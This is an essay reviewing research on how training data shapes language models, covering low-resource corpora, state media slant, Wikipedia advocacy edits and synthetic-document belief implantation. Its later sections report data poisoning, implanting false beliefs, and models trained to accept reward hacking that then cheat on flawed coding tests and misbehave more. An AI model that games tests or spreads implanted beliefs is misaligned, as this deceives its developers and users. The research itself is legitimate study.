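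The next filters remove pages that look unusual, for example because their words are very long or few of their lines end in punctuation. For several of these filters, Penedo and colleagues set each language's limits from its Wikipedia, or from the language identifier's training text if the language had no Wikipedia. In a language without a Wikipedia, a page may therefore have to resemble the Bible in these respects to pass. HPLT v2 also dropped documents of fewer than 500 characters, which would exclude many short posts and comments.

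Filters also let in text from larger neighbouring languages. A small error rate on Italian pages can produce more false "Sicilian" pages than there are real ones. When Oepen and colleagues checked their Sicilian data segment by segment, software identified 2% of the segments as Sicilian and 76% as Italian. The identifier had no label for Serbian in Latin script, so it labelled most such pages Bosnian. People who checked a sample of the Bosnian data found that roughly 70% of it was in another language. Penedo and colleagues reduced this problem by looking for words that are common in one language and rare in others. For about a third of their languages, more than 10% of the documents contained none of these words. They removed most such documents but kept those whose web address indicated the language, for example by including its name.

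When independent state media outlets block crawlers, controlled outlets make up a larger share of the state media pages collected. In English crawls, that share rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Li and colleagues attribute the rise since late 2024 to publishers opting out, because the number of pages from independent outlets fell several-fold while the number from controlled outlets changed much less. State media made up only 0.19% of English pages in 2025, so the shift has little effect on the English corpus. It could matter more in a language where public broadcasters supply 7% of the text. The audit can't show whether this has happened, because its data for other languages end in mid-2024.

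### When the authors do not speak the language

The number of articles in a Wikipedia edition is a poor guide to how much of the language it contains. Quartz reported on a teenager who wrote tens of thousands of articles for the Scots edition in respelled English. The Greenlandic edition filled up with machine translations posted by people who didn't speak Greenlandic. The two cases harm a training corpus in different ways. One person's invented spellings are consistent, so a model can easily learn them as a pattern. Machine translations contain an earlier system's mistakes, and a new translation system trained on them may repeat those mistakes.

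Automated copying produces similar results on a larger scale. Wikidata is a public database linked to Wikipedia that stores the names of people, places and things in many languages. In *Toward More Meaningful Resources for Lower-resourced Languages*, Lignos, Holley and colleagues (2022) examined its entries for Inuktitut, an Indigenous language of the Canadian Arctic. Only 429 of the 25,222 names were in the official Inuktitut script, and 97% of the names were identical to the English ones. Asturian, which has at most 450,000 speakers, had more than 5 million names, the fourth-largest number of any language, and 97% of them also matched the English. The match alone doesn't prove copying, since many names are the same in every language that uses the Latin alphabet, and 93.5% of the Spanish names matched too. But so few speakers are unlikely to have entered 5 million names by hand, and Lignos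 and colleagues suspect that bots did.

Errors in an encyclopedia can affect which pages filters keep from other sites. Penedo and colleagues required each document to contain at least two of its language's most common words, and they compiled the word lists automatically from collections that included Wikipedia. Some small Wikipedia editions contained so much English that many of the words on their lists were English. The researchers corrected for this, but without a correction, such a filter would favour English pages over pages in the language it was meant to select. A developer who took Scots Wikipedia as the standard for Scots could similarly discard pages by people who speak it.

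### What models learn from religious text

A model that has seen a language mainly in scripture might give religious answers to ordinary prompts or write in an old-fashioned style. The corpora make both plausible. In HPLT 3.0, for example, "Jehova", "Chiuta" (God) and "Yesu" (Jesus) are among the most frequent words in the Tumbuka data. But word counts only describe what goes into a model, so researchers would have to test its output separately.

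Rowe and colleagues trained small models from scratch to translate between Kiriol and both English and Portuguese, then tested them on 1,000 example sentences from a dictionary, on subjects such as food, family and work. They scored the translations from 0 to 100 with BLEU, which measures how many words and short phrases a translation shares with a human one. Models trained on about 36,000 sentences from the Bible and *The Watchtower*, a Jehovah's Witnesses magazine, averaged 4.23, which means the translations were nearly useless.

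Adding a few hundred other sentences from the same dictionary raised the score by 4.0 to 6.7 points. Even the smallest addition produced a substantial gain, though its 300 sentences made up less than 1% of the training data. Repeating 600 dictionary sentences five times worked better than including them once, but scores began to fall in most translation directions at ten repetitions. The best models, which also had a word list and some articles about donations, averaged 11.9.

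Part of this gain may come from style. Dictionary examples are short and simple, and the added sentences came from the same book as the test, so the models may have learned the style of the examples as well as more everyday vocabulary. A native speaker who rated samples for accuracy and fluency saw almost no difference between models trained with and without 600 of the dictionary sentences. Rowe and colleagues suspect that both sets of translations were too poor for a person to notice an improvement. The experiment shows that religious text alone is a weak basis for everyday translation, but it is weaker evidence that a few hundred sentences can fix the problem.

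Results from speech recognition are more reassuring. Meta's Massively Multilingual Speech project trained recognisers largely on recorded readings of the New Testament and found little bias towards religious language in their transcripts. However, a recogniser transcribes a recording, which limits how much the associations it learned in training can affect its output. A language model continuing an open-ended prompt in Tumbuka has no such constraint, so the finding may not apply to chatbots.

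### What models borrow from English

The Kiriol models learned only from their 36,000 sentences and a few additions. A large language model trained on Kiriol has usually also been trained on trillions of tokens in English and other major languages, and it can use what it learned there. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, the study that linked recall to a fact's frequency, also found that a model could recall some facts that were rare in a given language because it had learned them from English. Kazdan and colleagues found that a text and its translation push a more capable model's parameters in similar directions, which suggests a mechanism. A Tumbuka Bible may therefore largely repeat a book that such a model has already learned, and the model may mainly learn Tumbuka words from it.

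In the counting model, whatever a language model carries over from other languages acts as the prior. If its Tumbuka training text contains ten pages on whether divorce is acceptable, all against it, those pages may determine its answer when the prior is small but hardly affect it when the prior is large.

Transfer from English is incomplete, at least for skills. Issaka and colleagues cite recent evaluations in which models still perform much worse in many African languages than in English. Where transfer does work, it concentrates the sources of a model's answers in a different way. A model might answer a moral question in fluent Tumbuka with a view it learned from American websites, and a Tumbuka speaker would have no easy way to tell.

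English text also includes commentary on the Bible, criticism of it and arguments between denominations, whereas the Tumbuka corpus contains little besides scripture and the publications of religious organisations. The values in the Tumbuka text could therefore be more one-sided than those in the English text. However, the model may use the religious pages to learn how Tumbuka is written and take its moral views from elsewhere.

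The evidence described here can't show which of these happens. The corpus audits count pages, the Kiriol experiment compares wording with a reference translation, and the speech project looked for religious vocabulary. None of them tested a model's moral judgments. Even frequent religious words in a model's answers would be weak evidence about its values, because a language whose written form developed through Bible translation may use those words for ordinary purposes.

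A direct test would be to train two models on the same English text and equal amounts of Tumbuka, religious for one and secular for the other, then ask both the same moral questions in each language. But only about 260 Tumbuka documents come from outside the main religious sites, too few for a fair comparison. Researchers could instead use a well-documented language such as Finnish, limiting one model's Finnish text to a Bible and the other's to an equal amount of news. If the models gave different moral answers in Finnish but the same ones in English, the difference would have to come from the Finnish sources.

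## Does control of a country's media show up in a model's political answers?

Corpus audits count pages without testing what models answer, but researchers have done both for political questions. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses six studies to trace text scripted by the Chinese government into training data and then to the answers of commercial models. No single study covers the whole path, so the argument depends on how well the studies fit together.

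The researchers used two collections of what they call state-coordinated media. One contains about 530,000 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to scripts from the central government. The other contains almost 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought.

### State wording in the training data

Waight and colleagues compared these articles with the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open training collection built from Common Crawl. They looked for shared sequences of five words. If no sequence occurs twice in the same document, the similarity of two documents is

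shared sequences / √(sequences in the first × sequences in the second).

Two documents with 400 and 900 sequences that share 120 of them score 120/√(400 × 900) = 0.2, the threshold for a match. Research assistants checked pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3 and judged that in at least 85.6% of them, one document copied from the other or both copied from a common source.

More than 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese collection. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share that matched ranged from 3.3% to 24%, depending on the keyword. The share for football and the weather was close to the overall rate.

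Most matching documents share only some passages with the state's articles. Only 12.2% came from a known government or news site, and the ten sites with the most matches included a biotechnology company's and a machine manufacturer's. Counting pages by web address therefore misses most of this text. Li and colleagues used such a count when they attributed 0.2% of Chinese pages to state outlets. In Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026), Brandon Stewart, one of the researchers, describes official phrasing moving through newspapers, apps and reposts until it "looks like part of the broader information environment".

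The matching documents outnumber those from Chinese Wikipedia's site by 41 to one, but this ratio compares text found on any site with pages from just one. When the researchers searched CulturaX for Wikipedia's text in the same way, the ratio was about 12 to one.

Companies don't publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues tested commercial models for memorization. They chose the 1,000 twenty-word phrases that best distinguished state-coordinated articles from other Chinese text, then gave five OpenAI and Anthropic models the first ten words of each. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word. They completed common phrases from the rest of CulturaX, such as the disclaimers that websites attach to reposted articles, at the same rate or a lower one. The state phrases were also less predictable by a standard measure, so the models are unlikely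 to have completed them by guessing.

Many of these phrases are widely repeated political formulas, such as lists of official doctrines, so the test can't show which documents a model learned them from. The models could also reproduce some three-sentence passages from scripted articles, which is better evidence that the articles themselves were in their training data.

### Training on scripted news

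To test whether such text changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of three copies of Llama 2 13B, an open model originally trained on very little Chinese. One copy trained on scripted news, another on unscripted articles from state-controlled media, and the third on Chinese web pages that did not match the state-coordinated articles. Each copy trained on up to 64,000 examples of at most 512 tokens. The researchers then trained the copies to follow instructions, mostly in English, and asked them, in Chinese, 144 questions about China. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable than the answer from a base model given only the instruction training.

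After training on 6,400 examples of scripted news, at most 3.3 million tokens, the model's answer was more favourable to China almost 80% of the time. With no effect, the figure would be about 50%. Many small shifts could produce this result, because it measures how often answers became more favourable, not by how much. The researchers also had GPT-4o rate each answer separately, and the share that reflected well on China rose.

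The unscripted articles matter because any Chinese news might make the model more favourable, either by improving its Chinese or by exposing it to the usual tone of the state-controlled press. All three sets of documents made the answers more favourable, but scripted news had the largest effect. Waight and colleagues had matched the scripted and unscripted articles by topic, year and length, so the extra effect probably comes from something specific to the scripted ones. The match was loose, since the topics were as broad as "local politics". Articles based on the same script also repeat one another's wording, and the experiment can't separate the effect of that repetition from that of a stronger slant.

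The researchers published some of the models' answers after 64,000 training examples. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the base model and the one trained on general web pages said yes. The model trained on unscripted news said no and described a hybrid system, while the one trained on scripted news called China a democracy. But when asked whether local elections in China are fair, the model trained on general web pages also gave an unqualified yes and added that China has a multi-party system. A model can therefore give a favourable but false answer without training on scripted news.

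Waight and colleagues also asked the model trained on scripted news the same questions in other languages. The effect was strongest in traditional Chinese, weaker in Japanese and weaker still in Korean. These languages share progressively fewer tokens with the simplified Chinese of the training articles. Japanese, for example, uses many Chinese characters, so a Japanese question can use some of the parameters that training on the scripted news changed. English answers also shifted, but less than Chinese ones.

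The size of the shift differed between languages, which suggests that what the model learned is partly tied to the tokens in which it learned it. If training had made the model more favourable to the Chinese government in general, we would expect a similar shift in every language. The researchers tested too few languages to rule out other reasons for the differences, such as how well Llama 2 already handled each language. But they used the result to form a prediction they could test on commercial models, whose training data they could not change. If those models had learned from Chinese state media, their answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English.

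### The same questions in Chinese and English

Waight and colleagues first tested this prediction on GPT-3.5 in a preregistered experiment. They asked it 70 questions about China in both Chinese and English, then translated the answers so that each pair appeared in a single language. Nine research assistants, who did not know which answer came from which prompt, chose the more favourable one. On average, 75.3% of them chose the answer to the Chinese prompt. For 191 questions about other countries, the average was 52.8%, which is no different from chance, although the assistants tended to favour the Chinese prompt on some of these questions and the English prompt on others.

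The researchers then used language models as judges to compare four models on a larger set of questions. The answer to the Chinese prompt was more favourable to China in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude 3 Sonnet and 88.2% for the larger Claude 3 Opus. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, the figures were 72.6% and 84.0%. For questions about Russia and North Korea, the answer to the Chinese prompt was more favourable in 53.5% to 77.8% of comparisons. There was no clear pattern for Britain and the United States.

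Researchers' questions may differ from those of ordinary users, so the team repeated the comparison with 822 real prompts from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All mentioned Xi or the Communist Party. The four models again gave more favourable answers in Chinese. *State Media Influences LLM Responses*, a summary by DeepLearning.AI, gives the WildChat figures as nearly 75% for Claude 3 Sonnet and around 68% for GPT-4o.

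In a sample of WildChat conversations about Chinese politics, 30% of the users wanted information or an opinion, and 47% wanted the model to write something, such as a school essay. Any slant in that writing could reach people who never used the model.

### An audit of 37 countries

If state control of the media causes this difference, the difference should also appear in other countries. Waight and colleagues chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of a national language, so that one government's media policy could affect much of the text in that language. They asked the same four models roughly 134 questions per country about its political system, institutions and leaders, in both that language and English. They measured media freedom with the World Press Freedom Index from the campaign group Reporters Without Borders.

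The less free a country's press, the more the models' answers in its language favoured the country and its leaders compared with their English answers. Claude 3 Sonnet's local-language answer was more favourable than its English one in 75% of comparisons for the six countries with the least press freedom, and in 54% for the six with the most, according to DeepLearning.AI's summary. The pattern was much weaker for questions about individual leaders, particularly in the Claude models, which the researchers attribute to Claude's tendency to avoid judging politicians.

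This is a correlation across 37 countries, and countries with little press freedom differ from the others in many ways. For example, a model may be weaker in Turkmen than in Swedish and give blander, more polite answers in it. To check for this, the researchers asked about the United States and China in each of the 37 languages. If weak language skills made answers more favourable in general, answers about these two countries should also have been more favourable in the languages of less free countries. For the most part they were not, but answers about China were somewhat more favourable, so the slant was not always confined to a country's own government.

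### Other explanations

People may write more kindly about their own country than foreigners do, even when nobody censors them. A model that learned from such text would favour China when answering in Chinese, even without state control of the media. The 37-country audit is the best evidence that this isn't the full explanation, because in the languages of the freest countries the models showed little favouritism or were slightly more critical than in English. The result also held when the researchers compared local-language answers with Spanish ones, so it doesn't depend on the views of English-speaking writers. With Chinese as the comparison language, it held for every model except Claude 3 Sonnet.

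Ordinary sentiment and state control are harder to separate within China. Censorship removes criticism from forums and company websites as well as newspapers, so the general web pages in the Llama experiment were not free of state influence. They may have made the model more favourable because of patriotism, censorship or both. The audits also measure only how much two answers differ, not which is more accurate.

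A language model used as a judge could have its own bias, but for GPT-3.5 the human and machine judges gave similar results on similar sets of questions (75.3% and 72.6%). The researchers also used a sample of human labels to statistically correct the machine judgments, and the estimates changed little. Replacing Claude 3 Opus with GPT-4o as the judge of Claude's answers made little difference to the 37-country results, though the pattern for Claude was somewhat weaker when the judge read the answers in the local language instead of English. The human checks covered the comparison between Chinese and English, but not the Llama experiment.

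The Llama experiment is a poor guide to the size of the effect in commercial models. One of the journal's reviewers objected that companies mix state media with neutral and critical text, whereas this model trained on almost nothing but state media at that stage. The researchers replied that state wording makes up a large part of Chinese text on sensitive political topics, but agreed that they could not reproduce commercial training. They write in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* (2026) that recently added documents are more likely to influence a model. Wei and colleagues also found that texts planted late in training had more influence. Llama 2 had also been trained on very little Chinese text, so there were few other Chinese documents to offset the scripted news.

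A replication with Llama 3.1 8B gave similar results, so the effect is not limited to one model. The effect became smaller when the researchers translated the instruction data into Chinese. Post-training mainly in English may therefore leave more of a pretraining slant in other languages, which could explain part of the gap in commercial models. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, gave answers more favourable to China than GPT-4o's on 99% of the prompts, in English as well as Chinese. Direct control over a model may thus produce a slant in every language, whereas training text has more influence in the language it is written in.

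The researchers audited the paper's commercial models between late 2023 and early 2025. Review took almost a year and a half, and the models were old by the time the paper appeared in May 2026. The researchers therefore repeated the audits with newer models, including GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's latest, and published the results on a companion website. Across 38 countries, the correlation between press freedom and favourable local-language answers was −0.89. The newer models still gave more favourable answers about China in Chinese, and they completed the distinctive state phrases at considerably higher rates than the older ones. The new audits have the same limits as the originals and can't show which documents caused the pattern.

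### When an institution has the most influence

Waight and colleagues propose that an institution should influence models most when it publishes a large volume of text on a subject, phrases its main ideas consistently, and writes in a language that is scarce in the training data and largely confined to one country. The first two conditions fit the experiments on repetition, in which a model learns a claim only after seeing it often enough. The third limits the amount of competing text, which for an institution writing in English would come from publishers in many countries.

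China clearly meets the conditions on volume and phrasing. It only partly meets the third. About 71% of Chinese speakers live in mainland China, but Chinese text is plentiful. Turkmen is a clearer case of a scarce language, and state outlets supply about 8% of its web pages. The researchers have not varied the three conditions independently, so the role of each remains a hypothesis.

The researchers did test the language condition on a different kind of institution. Health ministries publish vaccination schedules in standard wording, and the schedules differ between countries. The researchers collected 1,128 recommended vaccine doses from 59 countries and asked three models, in each country's main language, at what age a child should receive each one. For the 487 doses on which a country's advice differed from that of the United States, they estimate that GPT-4o gave the country's own advice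 8% of the time if 60% of the language's speakers lived there, and 16.8% if 98% did.

The ministry's influence roughly doubled when its language was confined to one country, but even then the model's answer usually differed from the ministry's. The most common answer in every language was the American schedule, including for countries that don't follow it. The volume of American text can therefore outweigh a local institution even in that institution's own language. A vaccination schedule may also be too little text to meet the condition on volume.

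### Few sources are not always few documents

A single institution counts as one source even when it publishes thousands of documents. Souly and colleagues' 250 poisoned pages were few in both sources and documents. By contrast, the Chinese state's wording appears in more than 3 million documents, and even the Llama experiment used 6,400 examples before its first test. These results show that one institution can shift a model's answers by publishing on a large scale, but not that a handful of pages can shift a political opinion.

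In the counting model, suppose 10,000 documents discuss a political leader, and 2,400 of them carry a government's favourable account. That 24% matches the highest share of documents with state-media wording that Waight and colleagues found for any keyword, although a document that shares state media's wording may not share its verdict. If the other 7,600 documents are evenly divided and the prior is again worth ten documents, the favourable share is 6,205 out of 10,010, or 62%. Reversing the majority would require removing 2,401 favourable documents, but removing that one government's text would bring the share back to 50%.

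Censorship adds to this effect. If the government also suppresses half of the 3,800 critical documents, the favourable share rises to 6,205 out of 8,110, or 76.5%. In this example, deleting 1,900 documents moves the answer further than publishing 2,400 did. Searching a training corpus can't find the deleted documents, so measuring how much state text the corpus contains may understate a government's influence.

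The two kinds of concentration also need different remedies. A developer who finds 250 poisoned pages can delete them. Official wording that has spread to millions of pages is much harder to remove, because most of those pages belong to other publishers and contain other material. Deduplication would miss many of them because they share only passages. Adding independent text on the same subjects would dilute the official account, but little such text may exist in a language where one government controls most publishing.

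## Can a few documents shift a model's stance on a rarely discussed ethical question?

Campaigners can't publish as much as a government can, but they may still influence what a language model says about a moral question if hardly anyone else writes about it. Pro-Animal Wikipedians, a small group of volunteers, adds sourced material about animal welfare to Wikipedia articles on subjects such as restaurant chains, supermarkets and politicians. Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026), in *Small edits, large models*, studied 125 of these edits on 115 pages and concluded that the edits measurably shape how language models handle animal welfare.

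### Tracing the influence of 125 edits

The researchers began with TrackStar, the gradient-based ranking method. They paired each of 36 sections on animal welfare with another section of the same article, such as the company's history. They then ranked all 72 sections for 80 questions about animal welfare and for 90 other questions about the same companies and people. The welfare sections took 68% of the top five places for the welfare questions and 52% for the others, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

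They also fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model, on 236 documents. Half came from the advocates' edits and half were random passages from Wikipedia. They used MAGIC to estimate each document's counterfactual influence on the model's answers, and repeated the training with five random seeds, which changed the document order. In all five runs, the ten most influential documents for the animal-welfare questions were all edits by the advocates. A random ranking would put edits in all of the top ten places about once in 1,250 attempts. For the other questions, edits filled four to six of the top ten places.

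The edits that ranked highly in most runs contained specific, dated details, such as a restaurant group's promise to phase out eggs from battery cages and an animal-welfare organisation's complaint about the group's slow progress. Scorecard ratings and brief statements of a politician's position were less influential.

Finally, the researchers trained one copy of the model on the edits alone and another on the random passages alone. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better.

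| Model | Perplexity on the edits | Perplexity on the random passages |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 11.9 | 15.5 |
| Trained on the edits | 8.4 | 16.1 |
| Trained on the random passages | 12.4 | 11.4 |

Training on the edits lowered their perplexity by 29%. Brazilek and colleagues report a 32% reduction because they compare the resulting perplexity, 8.4, with that of the model trained on random passages, 12.4.

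### Why this is weak evidence about opinions

The rankings cover only the documents the researchers chose. Neither method searched a pretraining corpus, which would also contain news reports, company statements and academic papers on the same subjects. An edit that ranks first among 236 documents could still have negligible influence in a corpus of billions. TrackStar can also score a text the model never trained on, so its ranking does not show that a model learned anything from the edits.

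The random passages were also a weak comparison, because a section about cage-free eggs will usually help a model predict a question about cage-free eggs more than a random Wikipedia passage will. An egg producer's press release might have helped as much. Brazilek and colleagues acknowledge that they would need welfare text by other writers to separate the effect of the advocates' framing from that of their subject.

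Another problem is that the researchers measured how well the models predicted text, not what opinions they expressed. Some of the questions consist of a company's name followed by "animal welfare", and a model can get better at predicting those words without taking the animals' side. The drop in perplexity is also unremarkable, since training on the random passages lowered the perplexity of those passages by 26%. The abstract describes the test text as held out from training, but the method section mentions no such split. The researchers appear to have tested each model on the text it had just been trained on.

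They argue that the edits have already influenced the largest commercial models, with an effect only two to five times weaker. Developers often give Wikipedia extra weight and train on it more than once, so a model might see each edit nine times. But the estimate of two to five times compares the sizes of two pretraining corpora, whereas the experiment measured the edits in a fine-tuning set of 236 documents. They add that news stories and press releases repeat the same facts. This makes the facts easier to learn but reduces the difference that the edits themselves make.

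The authors disclose affiliations with animal-welfare research organisations, and Gnauck belongs to Pro-Animal Wikipedians. They recommend Wikipedia editing to other advocates as a cheap way to influence AI. Their stake in the result is no reason to doubt the measurements, but a replication by people without one would be valuable.

### Which wording shifts a model's preferences

In *Assert, don't describe*, Brazilek and Harper Dunn used a more direct test of stance. They wrote 50 questions with two possible answers each. One answer takes the animals' side, while the other acknowledges the concern but reaches a different conclusion, for example by accepting a trade-off. The two answers share almost all their vocabulary about animals, so knowing the words gives a model little reason to prefer either. The preference score is

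average log-probability per token of the pro-animal answer − the same average for the other answer.

The researchers adopted this test after finding a flaw in perplexity. Passages with moral vocabulary at first seemed to affect perplexity strongly, but the effect almost disappeared when they rewrote the passages so that both versions contained nearly the same words about animal welfare. The model had learned the vocabulary and not the stance. The same objection applies to the perplexity result for the Wikipedia edits.

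The training data consisted of 1,000 pairs of passages, each passage about 140 characters long. The passages in each pair differed in one of ten features. In one pair, for example, a "moral duty" to free trapped animals became a "protocol". For each feature, the researchers trained one copy of a model on 100 passages with the feature and another on 100 without it, again with five seeds. They did this for Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B, a larger open model. The table shows the difference in preference score between the two copies.

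| Feature of the training text | Llama 3.2 1B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Asserted certainty | +0.192 | +0.013 (not significant) |
| Moral vocabulary | +0.174 | +0.073 |
| Emotion words | +0.171 | +0.043 (not significant) |
| Evaluative claims | +0.164 | +0.039 (not significant) |
| Narrative structure | +0.162 | +0.029 |
| Severe harm | +0.103 | +0.110 |
| Events in the immediate present | +0.069 | +0.069 |
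| Concrete sensory detail | −0.064 | −0.072 |
| Hedging | −0.142 | −0.095 |

The tenth feature, writing in the first person, had no significant effect on either model. A difference of 0.192 means the per-token ratio of the two answers' probabilities was about 21% higher. That is a noticeable shift from 100 passages totaling only about 14,000 characters.

However, both models preferred the pro-animal answer on 48 of the 50 questions before any of this training. Llama's preference score started at 0.774. Training on passages that asserted things with certainty lowered it to 0.688, and training on uncertain ones lowered it to 0.496, so the largest effect in the table is the difference between two reductions. Llama's highest score, 0.891, came from training on passages with moral vocabulary. These small sets of passages mostly weakened or preserved a stance that Llama already had. In the counting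 model, this would be a case where neighbouring topics supply a large prior that already favours one side.

The grammar of the answers may explain part of the effect. The pro-animal answers were slightly more declarative and the others made more concessions, so a model trained on assertive sentences might favour the pro-animal answers for their style. This explanation best fits the effects of certainty and hedging, and it doesn't easily explain the effect of describing severe harm. The five seeds reused the same passages, so the significance tests don't show whether 100 different passages would have the same effect.

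If the result holds, it suggests that advocates have limited influence through Wikipedia, because its neutral-tone rules discourage the moral vocabulary and open evaluation that shifted Llama most.

### Political opinions from 100 examples

Researchers had already produced much larger shifts in opinion by training models on partisan answers. In *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, Chen, He and colleagues (2024) collected about 6,000 prompts on six topics in American politics and had GPT-4 write a left-leaning and a right-leaning response to each. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B on 1,000 responses about a single topic, all leaning the same way. GPT-4 then classified each model's new answers, which gave the model a score from −1 (all left-leaning) to 1 (all right-leaning).

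The models moved towards the side they were trained on, including on other topics. For example, after training on right-leaning answers about race, GPT-3.5 gave strongly right-leaning answers about science. The researchers had removed training prompts that also concerned one of the other topics, so direct overlap is unlikely to explain this.

As few as 100 examples could be enough to shift a model's stance. Training Llama 2 on 100 left-leaning answers about gender and sexuality moved its score on immigration from roughly neutral to about −0.7. The same number of right-leaning answers hardly changed that score, though they shifted the model's views on race and the economy. Mixing 1,000 partisan examples with about 50 times as many ordinary ones still produced a substantial shift.

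These scores may overstate how partisan the models would be in normal use. The researchers' template for generating responses asked for "a distinct political ideology", which encourages a model to choose a side. GPT-4 also wrote the training answers and judged the results, so a model could score highly by imitating how GPT-4 writes partisan answers. To check this, Chen and colleagues gave the models the 62 questions of the Political Compass, a public test with its own scoring system, and found shifts in the same directions.

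American politics is one of the most heavily documented subjects on the web, so thin coverage can't explain these shifts. The examples came after pretraining and had the same form as the test, a prompt followed by an opinionated answer. A small set of examples at this stage can therefore outweigh a large pretraining literature, though the effect can fade quickly with further training. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained a model on about 3,000 synthetic documents favouring compassion for animals. Its advantage over a model trained on questions and answers disappeared after 5,000 ordinary training examples.

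### Implanting a belief with synthetic documents

Synthetic document fine-tuning teaches a model a claim by training it on machine-written documents that all assume the claim is true, without showing it any example answers. *Social Priors* (2026) lists earlier uses of the method to implant beliefs about the world, a model's own training and how AI systems behave, and extends the method to beliefs about the people who use a model.

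Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested how deeply models accept such claims by implanting 24 false ones, one at a time. For each claim, they started with a description of a world in which it was true. A language model proposed kinds of document, such as news articles and textbooks, then drafted and revised the texts. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages, and put a masked tag before each synthetic document. Without the web pages and the tag, the model brought up the claim in unrelated conversations.

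In further tests with 500, 2,000 and 10,000 documents, belief typically emerged between 2,000 and 10,000, or roughly 1 to 5 million tokens. With the same amount of training, repeating 2,000 documents worked about as well as using 40,000 different ones for the more plausible claims, but it lowered agreement with one implausible claim from 80% to 50%. More varied documents also helped the model apply a claim in new situations. Replacing fictional experts and institutions with well-known ones made no difference.

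For each claim, the method used many documents that all came from one description. Its results are therefore better evidence of what a single prolific institution could do than of what a handful of pages could do.

### Testing a belief under challenge

One of the false claims was that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. Slocum and colleagues tested whether the model used this claim when writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. They then told the model that its recent training had included something false and asked it to answer from first principles, or to find the error in a text that made the claim. In another test, a second model argued against the claim for four turns.

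Models given a claim only in their prompt often abandoned it under this pressure. Models trained on the documents mostly defended it, except when it contradicted basic knowledge. Asking Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, to think longer made little difference.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, used a shorter challenge in which a simulated user asked the model if it was sure, then said that authoritative sources disagreed. They trained a separate copy of Qwen3-8B on 10,000 documents for each of 25 false facts, and compared these copies with a single model trained to believe any fact placed inside a special tag in its prompt. The copies each trained on one fact kept asserting it more often when challenged than the single model did with its tagged facts.

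With the tag method, adding documents helped little beyond about 100 per training fact. The model acted on new facts, without mentioning the prompt, 21% of the time after training on one document per fact, 28% after 100 and 32% after 500. These figures measure how well the model learned to trust the tag in general. They don't show that 100 documents would be enough to implant one fact without the tag.

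### Is an unfamiliar claim easier to implant?

Slocum and colleagues sorted their claims into four classes by plausibility. The first described events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries. The second gave false but believable accounts of earlier events, and the third contained technical falsehoods that only an expert would notice. The least plausible claims, such as gravity following an inverse cube law, contradicted basic knowledge.

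Plausible claims were easier to implant. The probability the model initially assigned to a claim explained about 60% of the variation in success on most tests. After training on the inverse cube law, the model used it to solve physics problems but could still identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

The researchers also trained a simple classifier on a smaller model's internal activity to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements. It detected most of the falsehoods but missed all those about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

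The claims about later events are less informative than they seem, because many denied a surprising real event and so were already plausible to the model before any training. In an exception to the general pattern, Sutradhar and Roger found that their model had more trouble with events that came after its training data when a fact appeared only in the prompt's tag. It had no information about those events from training and tended to name the prompt as its source.

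A model's stance on a rarely discussed question is easiest to shift when related topics also leave the question open. Few people write about pain in farmed shrimp, but a claim that shrimp enjoy being boiled would still conflict with what a model has learned about animals in general.

### From false facts to moral claims

Slocum and colleagues tested only factual beliefs. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) tested a claim about how a model should behave. The claim was about reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting flaws in a test. About 56,000 synthetic documents presented this as acceptable because it helps developers find the flaws.

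Llama 3.3 70B seemed to accept the claim. It approved of reward hacking when asked, defended it in a debate and judged its own cheating more favourably. The researchers then trained it on 103 coding problems whose incorrect tests rewarded cheating. Models that learn to cheat this way can start to misbehave in other situations, apparently because they associate cheating with bad conduct. A model that really considered cheating acceptable should have been less prone to such misbehaviour.

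Training on the documents made models misbehave more after they learned to cheat. These models scored 0.37 to 0.55 on a scale where higher scores mean more misbehaviour, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had not seen the documents. By contrast, telling an ordinary model during training that cheating was acceptable prevented most of the increase in misbehaviour.

In another experiment, the documents linked reward hacking to ethical stances previously unrelated to it. Models that then learned to cheat adopted those stances. Jose and Stastny conclude that synthetic documents can create new associations but do not easily override existing ones. A rarely discussed moral question may have fewer associations to override, which would make a model's stance on it easier to shift. But their result shows that a model can endorse a moral claim in every interview without applying it as its answers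 suggest.

### Does the effect stay on its topic?

Brazilek and colleagues report that the Wikipedia edits affected only questions about animal welfare. For other questions about the same companies, the difference in influence between the edits and the random passages was 6 to 30 times smaller, but still statistically significant in four of the five runs. These questions were about topics such as store counts and company history, so they could not have revealed a broader change in the model's politics or character.

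Other small datasets have had much wider effects. Betley and colleagues (2025) found that training on outdated bird names could make a model behave as if it lived in the 19th century. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) cites this example and another from commercial training, where a dataset meant to teach business skills made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest.

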